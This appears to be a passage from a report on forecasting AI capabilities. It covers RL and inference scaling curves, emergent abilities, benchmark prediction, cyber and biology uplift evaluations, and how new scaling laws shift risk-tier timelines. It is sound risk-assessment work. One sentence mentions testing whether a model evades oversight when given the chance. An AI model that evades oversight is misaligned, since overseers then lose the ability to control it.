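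R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues report a B of about 2 for their best recipe in one set of runs. With that value, the curve gives these results:

| RL compute | Share of the possible gain achieved |
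| --- | --- |
| One third of M | 10% |
| M | 50% |
| 3 times M | 90% |
| 10 times M | 99% |

The middle of this curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis. A forecaster who saw only the first three points might expect the next tenfold increase in compute to help as much as the last, even though hardly any of the gain remains.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and predicting the rest. In the largest test, they used results up to 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the pass rate up to 100,000, and the measured values followed the prediction closely. The method also worked on a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they used results up to 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the pass rate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of their recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

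The ceiling, or the highest score the model can reach, depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Training on more problems at each step, or allowing longer reasoning, slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A company that compared these options only in short runs could therefore choose the wrong one, as it could with the LSTM and the transformer. A company that found a better recipe would also have to discard its old curve, including its estimate of the ceiling.

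These predictions covered two- to threefold increases in compute, while Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so a good fit on them is weak evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of tasks. Khatri and colleagues left agents that take many actions in sequence to future work.

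Companies have since reported steady gains over long runs. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL training for MAI-Thinking-1 so that the model would keep improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute over many thousands of steps. In April 2026, Meta described smooth gains for its Muse Spark model, including on tasks that were not part of its training. Both companies were presenting their own products, and a straight stretch of a curve is as consistent with the middle of an S-curve, which eventually levels off, as with a scaling law that has no ceiling.

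Independent work from October 2026 is more cautious. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, mathematically justified both straight and S-shaped curves as approximations over part of a run, but how reliably the curves predicted later performance varied with the training data and the type of task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. One reason to expect prediction to be harder in RL than in pre-training is that the model produces its own training data, so the data change as the model does, while pre-training text stays fixed.

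Compute may also be the wrong variable for predicting the performance of agents. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats environments (such as different websites or code repositories in which an agent can act), tasks, and recorded attempts as separate inputs. In its experiments, performance improved fastest with the number of environments and slowest with the number of attempts. Dividing the budget accordingly made training up to 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice of collecting more attempts. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a further input, the variety of harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools. If these results hold at large scale, a developer could improve its agents considerably by building more varied environments, and outsiders who track only FLOP would not detect the improvement.

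### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more often. If the abilities already exist, evaluators should be able to find them before RL by giving the model enough attempts.

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to train two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 maths problems. They compared the success rate on a single attempt with the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, especially in maths, RL raised the single-attempt success rate but lowered the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts. The trained model succeeded more often on problems it could solve, but no longer solved some that the original model had occasionally solved.

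On a planning task called BoxNet, however, RL raised Qwen's success rate on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues found that coverage generally increased most on tasks like this one, where the original model had rarely succeeded.

They also used a language model to classify the strategies in the written solutions. After RL, Qwen used 2.66 different strategies per question on average, down from 3.24. About 13% of its solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. RL did not necessarily create these strategies, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one. Testing the base model many times would thus have given early warning of some later abilities, but on a task like BoxNet it would have underestimated the model's performance after RL.

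### Ord's argument about cost

A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that this is easy to overlook. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used o1's charts to argue that the compute required will soon limit progress. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he read each chart as covering a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much.

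Later charts showed roughly the same pattern. In OpenAI's results for o3, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 seemed to help about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens.

Scaling up RL was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this equal level of spending in July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap growth in RL was almost over and that further gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning. A company pays for training once but for reasoning every time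 someone uses the model. In one early example, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its base model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the harder tasks RL makes possible often need long and expensive reasoning, but it questions the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts had few points. The axis on the training chart probably measured RL compute alone, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Epoch AI also points out that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues produced a line more than twice as steep as an older method's, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

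Epoch AI's other objection is that inference quickly gets cheaper. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took around 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and around 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold over a full year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that inference costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Costs may fall more slowly in practice than on benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks.

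The evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is too weak to support a forecast. The figure comes from reading a few charts, mostly about one kind of exam, and the slope of an S-curve varies along its length. Ord's point about the total cost of training does not depend on this figure. Falling prices address his worry about lasting costs but do little for the first users of a new capability. A dangerous ability might therefore be affordable at first only to a few well-funded groups, then become available to many more people within a year or two.

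### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was probably the first numbered GPT model trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI explains this with a rough example. Suppose that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. If reasoning techniques let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training and the same post-training, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then spend somewhat more than $22 million and get a better model for less than GPT-4.5 cost.

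OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because it faced pressure from competitors and post-training a larger model needs more experiments and more high-quality training tasks. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI expected the decrease to be temporary. Post-training compute, it argued, was growing fast enough to soon make up a large part of the total, and developers could not keep up that pace for much more than a year. This agrees with Ord about how much compute further RL requires. Still, for about a year, ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above a more capable successor.

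### Token budgets in the UK's cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how inference compute affects models' cyber skills, which are potentially dangerous. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests carried out with the security company Irregular. Models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and had a tool to summarise earlier work so that they would not run out of memory. Their success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

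Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% with 50 million, enough to change the conclusion of a risk assessment.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success on short cyber tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026. The larger budget also made the trend in time horizons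 over the past year about 60% steeper.

Tests with low token budgets especially underestimate what models can do on long tasks. In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, with a lot of variation. One test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

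Cyber tasks suit this kind of scaling because an agent can see whether a step has worked and try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found much more mixed results when they ran six models on five other tests, with larger budgets than published evaluations normally use.

| Test | Usual budget, at most | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
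| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already high. But on HealthBench, a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference.

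McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted a problem as solved if any was correct, even when the model did not know which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points if the models were told after each one whether it was right, and 9 points if they were not. A user who cannot check answers would therefore get less from the same tokens than these curves suggest.

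*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests whether one long attempt uses its tokens better than many fresh ones. It measures performance with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one group contains ten times as many independent attempts as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to be in the larger group. Repeated sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task. An agent that gains less than this from a longer attempt would do better to start again.

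### Capability that depends on spending

A reasoning model's score measures its performance at one inference budget. If performance is still rising with compute at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators assessing misuse need to know both what an ordinary user can get from the model for a few cents and what a determined group can get for thousands of dollars. The gap between these may be larger than the gap between two successive models at the same budget. Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full capability during testing, should therefore include large token budgets.

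As with other post-training techniques, the range can widen after release. The company can raise the limit on reasoning or train the model further with RL, and users can run more attempts in parallel. For example, OpenAI's extra programming training and a strategy for choosing submissions raised o1's rating in simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 1,673 to 1,807.

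Lower prices let more people afford the upper part of the range, though access grows more slowly than the trend of prices falling 5 to 10 times a year suggests. Much of that trend comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer or cheaper tokens. An older model benefits only from better hardware and more efficient software for running it. Some models also stop improving well before the budget is spent. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off within AISI's budget of 100 million tokens, apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps.

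## From predicted loss to predicted dangerous capabilities

To estimate how much harm a future model could do, assessors often start with the compute that will go into it. They then reason in four steps, from compute to loss, from loss to benchmark scores, from those scores to a dangerous capability, and from the capability to harm. For cyber offence, they go from FLOP to prediction error, then to a score on practice hacking exercises, then to the ability to break into a defended network, and finally to the damage real attackers would do. Each step needs its own evidence, and there is less evidence for the later steps.

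Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that overall loss falls smoothly as models grow, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model scored 60%.

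Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific capability to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to the answer to an addition problem. If the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, the probability of the right token rises from under 1% to about 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.000005, which is too little to notice.

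### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The step from compute to loss is the most reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to small models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

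OpenAI also tried to predict a capability. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it took the logarithm of a model's pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms, and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. If the typical pass rate is 10%, the left-hand side is 2.30. Enough extra compute to halve the left-hand side would raise the typical pass rate to 32%, and enough to halve it again would raise the rate to 56%.

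Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of its compute to predict its pass rate on six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty, and registered the predictions. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

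OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of these groups. It could estimate a pass rate only if the small models sometimes solved the problem, and measuring a rate close to zero takes very many attempts. This is a serious gap for risk assessment, because the capabilities assessors worry about most are often ones that small models don't visibly have.

The report also describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by what was known at the time rather than by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so a forecaster extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

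In 2023, GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so a forecast based on pre-training also worked for the finished model. Forecasters can no longer safely assume this for reasoning models such as o1, which makes their capabilities harder to forecast.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of the paper's examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause and proposed training a model with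 a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design but several times as much compute as either model.

Some training techniques also seemed to work only in large models. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design.

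A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for getting closer to the correct answer. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

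Their explanation is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs L correct tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is about p^L, assuming that the errors are independent. The same sum applies to a task with 20 steps that all have to succeed:

| Success rate on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
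| 0.50 | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. An evaluator who gave a hundred such tasks to a model with a step success rate of 0.80 would have about a 31% chance of seeing no successes, and might then conclude that the model lacks the ability.

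Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact matches as correct, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models sometimes gave exactly the right answer, and did so more often than chance.

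This also explains why OpenAI worked with logarithms. The logarithm of p^L is L times the logarithm of p, so taking logarithms turns a success rate that rises sharply into a quantity that changes smoothly. But the evaluator still has to measure the small models' success rate. If that rate is one in a million, measuring it directly is hopeless, and the evaluator has to test the steps separately.

The jump in the last column matters if an attack does damage only when all 20 steps succeed. Scoring individual steps gives earlier warning of that jump. The jump can also come from inference compute alone. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of steps, always notices when a step fails, and can retry it once with the same odds. Its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 12% to 82% with no further training.

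### What remains of emergence

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation. They found that the loss on correct answers improved in small models even where the scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo partly answered these objections by showing that the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

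Some abilities still appear abruptly when measured with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applied the Brier score to MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, and found that performance began to rise sharply only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token. It also found that the timing was partly random, so two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can gain the same ability at different points. Altering a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, could bring out an ability before it arose naturally.

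The review in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. That seems right, so assessors should use finer metrics without assuming that they will always show gradual change.

Changes inside a network might help predict when an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports experiments on small transformers in which a known internal change preceded the ability. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step of the internal change, so a change at step 10,000 would point to the ability appearing around step 11,900. The method requires researchers to already know which internal change precedes the ability, and the paper states that its use on frontier models has not been established.

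### How often benchmark scores follow loss

A smooth curve can still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On a typical benchmark, the logarithm of the probability each model assigned to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the wrong options, the share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

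To predict a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to predict the probability it gives to every wrong option as well as to the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the link with compute, although the same metric had smoothed out the jumps in LaMDA's scores.

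Average performance across many tests is easier to predict than performance on a single test. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) predicted the average error over 17 tests for models trained with more than 20 times the compute of those used to fit the curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tests from that study individually. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to fit, or showed no trend.

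Small choices could also reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to score better when loss was measured on held-out C4 text, but the C4 models seemed to score better when it was measured on computer code. In other cases the testing set-up mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's.

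As Lourie and colleagues point out, these are failures of current practice on data from two projects, and better methods might reduce them. Later results are more encouraging. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited dataset, all fell on a single curve linking loss to performance. For difficult tests, performance was measured as the probability the model gave to the reference answer, which small models can improve even when they get almost every question wrong. For easier tests, it was measured as accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that individual tests often scale unpredictably.

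The link between loss and capability seems to depend most on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which the link held across changes in scale, network design and even tokeniser, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. On this evidence, the old link remains usable when network design improves, but may fail when data selection improves.

An assessor can therefore have some confidence in a forecast of average performance. A dangerous capability is more like one of the 46 individual tests, for which forecasts are less likely to be right.

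### Predicting hard tasks from easy benchmarks

Outsiders usually can't afford to train a series of models, and developers often keep their training compute secret. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided both problems by using existing models. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. A family, such as Llama 2, is a set of models of different sizes from one developer. The benchmarks included tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

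Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarize many scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores, called a component, that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first reflected a kind of general ability, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

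Within a family, each component S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from their compute than others. An S-shaped curve, shared by all the families, then links the three components to the success rate on a harder task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b

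Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b using models already tested on the harder task. If x rises in equal steps from −3 to −1, 1 and 3, the success rate goes from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%. Steady progress on ordinary benchmarks can therefore produce what looks like a sudden leap on a harder one.

This is useful when someone finds a new scaling law. The discovery changes θ and ν, which makes forecasts from compute wrong, but the link from the components to the harder task may still hold. An assessor who knows nothing about the new method could run the standard benchmarks on the new model and use the scores to predict its performance on the harder task. One proposal for deciding which models the EU's rules should cover builds on this approach.

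Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. For most tests, they fitted the curves to models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The curves accurately predicted how larger models would perform on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Predictions from training compute were much less accurate. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate.

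They also used results from much weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks. The predictions relied heavily on programming scores. This is the closest their work comes to predicting autonomy, but they tested the predictions only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark, and only on GPT-4 for the other.

These tests mostly used simple prompts. Ruan and colleagues left heavy inference compute and further fine-tuning to future work, and both are now important sources of new capability. Their method also assumes that benchmark questions have not leaked into the training data, but OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. A leak raises the measured components without raising the underlying ability, so the prediction for the harder task is too high. RL aimed at popular benchmarks could have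 a similar effect.

### Cyber, biology and autonomy

Successful predictions so far have covered short programs, word puzzles, arithmetic and harmless agent tasks. The evidence that dangerous capabilities can be predicted is much weaker.

AISI's curves of cyber-offence success against token budget come from testing finished models. They show how performance responds to inference compute, but not whether anyone could have predicted that performance before training. In a simulated attack on a company network, counting the steps an agent completes gives earlier warning than waiting for the first complete attack. But the simulation leaves out some of what makes a real network hard to attack, such as staff who respond to unusual activity.

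Biology offers fewer such measurements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. This result is worrying, but it covers only part of the work. Someone still has to get the materials, do the procedure by hand and diagnose any failures, and a written test measures those skills only indirectly. The document also notes that some developers could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, and it describes the science of these evaluations as not yet fully mature.

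The direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to compare people who have it with people who don't. The difference is called uplift. Such studies can take months, and a developer may have released several new models by then. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes estimating uplift for a new model from its benchmark scores:

uplift ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + …

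Studies of older models would supply the coefficients β. The useful benchmarks would depend on the danger, for example graduate-level biology exams for biological risk, and coding and exploit-writing tests for cyber risk. The hardest problem with this proposal is probably a lack of data. A formula with four benchmarks has four coefficients to estimate, so it would fit data from only four or five models almost perfectly, and that fit would be little evidence that it could predict the next model. A straight-line formula would also miss the steep part of an S-curve.

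Autonomy is also difficult to predict because the 20-step calculation treats each step as independent. An agent working for days can lose track of its goal or build on an early mistake, but it can also catch and fix mistakes. Even if the steps were independent, small differences in the success rate per step would compound over a long task. If a forecaster can only narrow that rate to between 0.97 and 0.99, the chance of completing 20 steps ranges from 54% to 82%.

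### From capability to harm

Even if an assessor predicts a model's capability correctly, the risk also depends on how attackers and defenders respond. If a model's chance of completing an attack rises from 12% to 82%, the number of successful attacks goes up about sevenfold, provided that the number of attempts and the quality of the defences stay the same. But a cheaper model could bring in more attackers, and companies could use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses. The effect also depends on what attackers could already do without the model. A scaling law that relates capability to compute doesn't account for any of these factors.

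Assessors can also miss a danger because nobody thought to look for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. The developer had a narrow use in mind, but players found that they could steer the game to almost any subject, which gave them access to the full range of the model's abilities. A model that accepts a wider range of inputs can have more abilities that no benchmark covers.

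### What a new scaling law lets an assessor infer

How much of the old evidence survives depends on what the new law changes:

| The discovery improves | What the assessor can probably still use | What needs a fresh test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The split between model size and data, or the network design | The old link between loss and average benchmark scores, if the training data are similar | Each dangerous capability, because individual tasks often depart from the average |
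| The choice of training data | The standard benchmarks themselves, but perhaps not the old link between loss and scores | The benchmarks first, then the dangerous capabilities |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores on similar tasks, as a rough guide | Tasks both like and unlike those used in training |
| The use of inference compute | Success rates on single steps, as a starting point | Complete tasks, with large budgets and chances to retry |

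For cyber offence, an assessor could use the new law to estimate how soon a model might complete a long attack, then run the attack in a realistic simulation. In biology, a forecast of better exam scores would be a reason to start an uplift study early, because the study takes so long, but it would not replace the study. For loss of control, a more capable model could do more harm, but the assessor still has to test how the model behaves when it has a chance to evade oversight. In each case, a high forecast is a good reason to test sooner, but a low one is weak evidence of safety, especially if it is based on small models that never completed the task.

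## Revising a capability forecast after a new scaling law

Companies and regulators want to know when a dangerous capability is likely to arrive because safeguards take time to build. Signatories to the Code are also asked for such forecasts. A new scaling law can bring the forecast date forward by months or years. Forecasters usually estimate the date in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute, effective compute triples even if training compute stays the same.

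### From growth rates to a date

Suppose a company has defined a risk tier, a level of capability at which it would need stronger safeguards, and expects a model to reach it with 100 times today's effective compute. Training compute grows 5 times a year. Efficiency, meaning how much developers get out of each FLOP, grows 3 times a year. Both rates are illustrative. Together they multiply effective compute by 15 every year, and the time to the tier in years is

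t = log(R / G) / log(c × e)

R is the multiple of today's effective compute that the tier requires. G is the one-off gain from a discovery and equals 1 if there is none. The annual growth factors for compute and efficiency are c and e. Without a discovery, t is log 100 / log 15, or 1.7 years.

| What the discovery does | Months to the tier |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the old forecast) | 20.4 |
| One-off gain of 3 times | 15.5 |
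| One-off gain of 10 times | 10.2 |
| One-off gain of 30 times | 5.3 |
| Efficiency grows 6 times a year from now on, instead of 3 | 16.2 |
| One-off gain of 10 times, and efficiency grows 6 times a year | 8.1 |

A one-time tenfold gain saves about ten months, even if the tier is five years away, because the old trend would have taken ten months to deliver the same gain. A lasting rise in efficiency growth from 3 to 6 times a year shortens the remaining time by a fifth, so it saves more than the one-time gain if the old forecast put the tier more than about four years away. The lasting rise is also harder to notice, because after a full year effective compute is only twice what the old forecast predicted.

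Some discoveries, like the transformer, improve compute efficiency more as training compute grows. If a tenfold efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute, the capability tier is about 9 months away.

The least certain number in the calculation is probably the compute multiple of 100. The company defines its tier by what a model can do, so forecasters have to estimate how much compute that ability requires, and they have little evidence to go on. If the true multiple is anywhere from 30 to 300, the old forecast ranges from 15 to 25 months, even before accounting for the new scaling law. The gain from the new method is also uncertain, because a method that gives a tenfold gain on a maths benchmark may give a much smaller one for planning a cyberattack.

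### Counting a discovery twice

The threefold annual growth in efficiency is an average over past discoveries, so a forecaster who uses it already assumes that researchers will keep making them. Adding the full value of each new discovery on top will count some progress twice.

If the tenfold gain is all the efficiency progress that developers will make this year, the surprise is only a factor of 3.3, because the old forecast already allowed for a factor of 3. The tier then moves from 20 months away to 15. If ordinary improvements continue at their usual rate alongside the discovery, the whole factor of ten is a surprise, and the tier is 10 months away.

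If efficiency triples every year, it grows tenfold every 25 months. A field that made all its progress through tenfold discoveries would therefore need one about every two years to stay on trend. If a forecaster has assumed steady growth through two years without one, the next big discovery may only raise efficiency to the level the forecast already assumed.

Forecasters should measure the new model and compare the result with what the old forecast predicted for that date. Only the difference should change the forecast. They also need to know which years the trend covers, because an average already allows for rare, large discoveries only if its period includes some, such as the transformer and the Chinchilla split.

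### How fast efficiency grows

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year if spread evenly. Both estimates concern how well models predict text, so they leave out most of what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have added.

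The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a rough check. It combines many benchmarks into one number, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.3 in June 2024 with about a seventh of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of just under 5 each year. But nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute GPT-4 took, and Epoch AI's range for it puts the factor anywhere from 2.3 to 8.8.

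Comparing two models also mixes progress over time with differences between companies. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A month earlier, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times as much. One month of progress across the field can't explain a gap that large, so some of it must come from differences between the companies.

The tier in the example is 25 months away if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, and 17 months away if it grows by a factor of 5.3. The uncertainty about ordinary progress is almost as large as the effect of a tenfold discovery.

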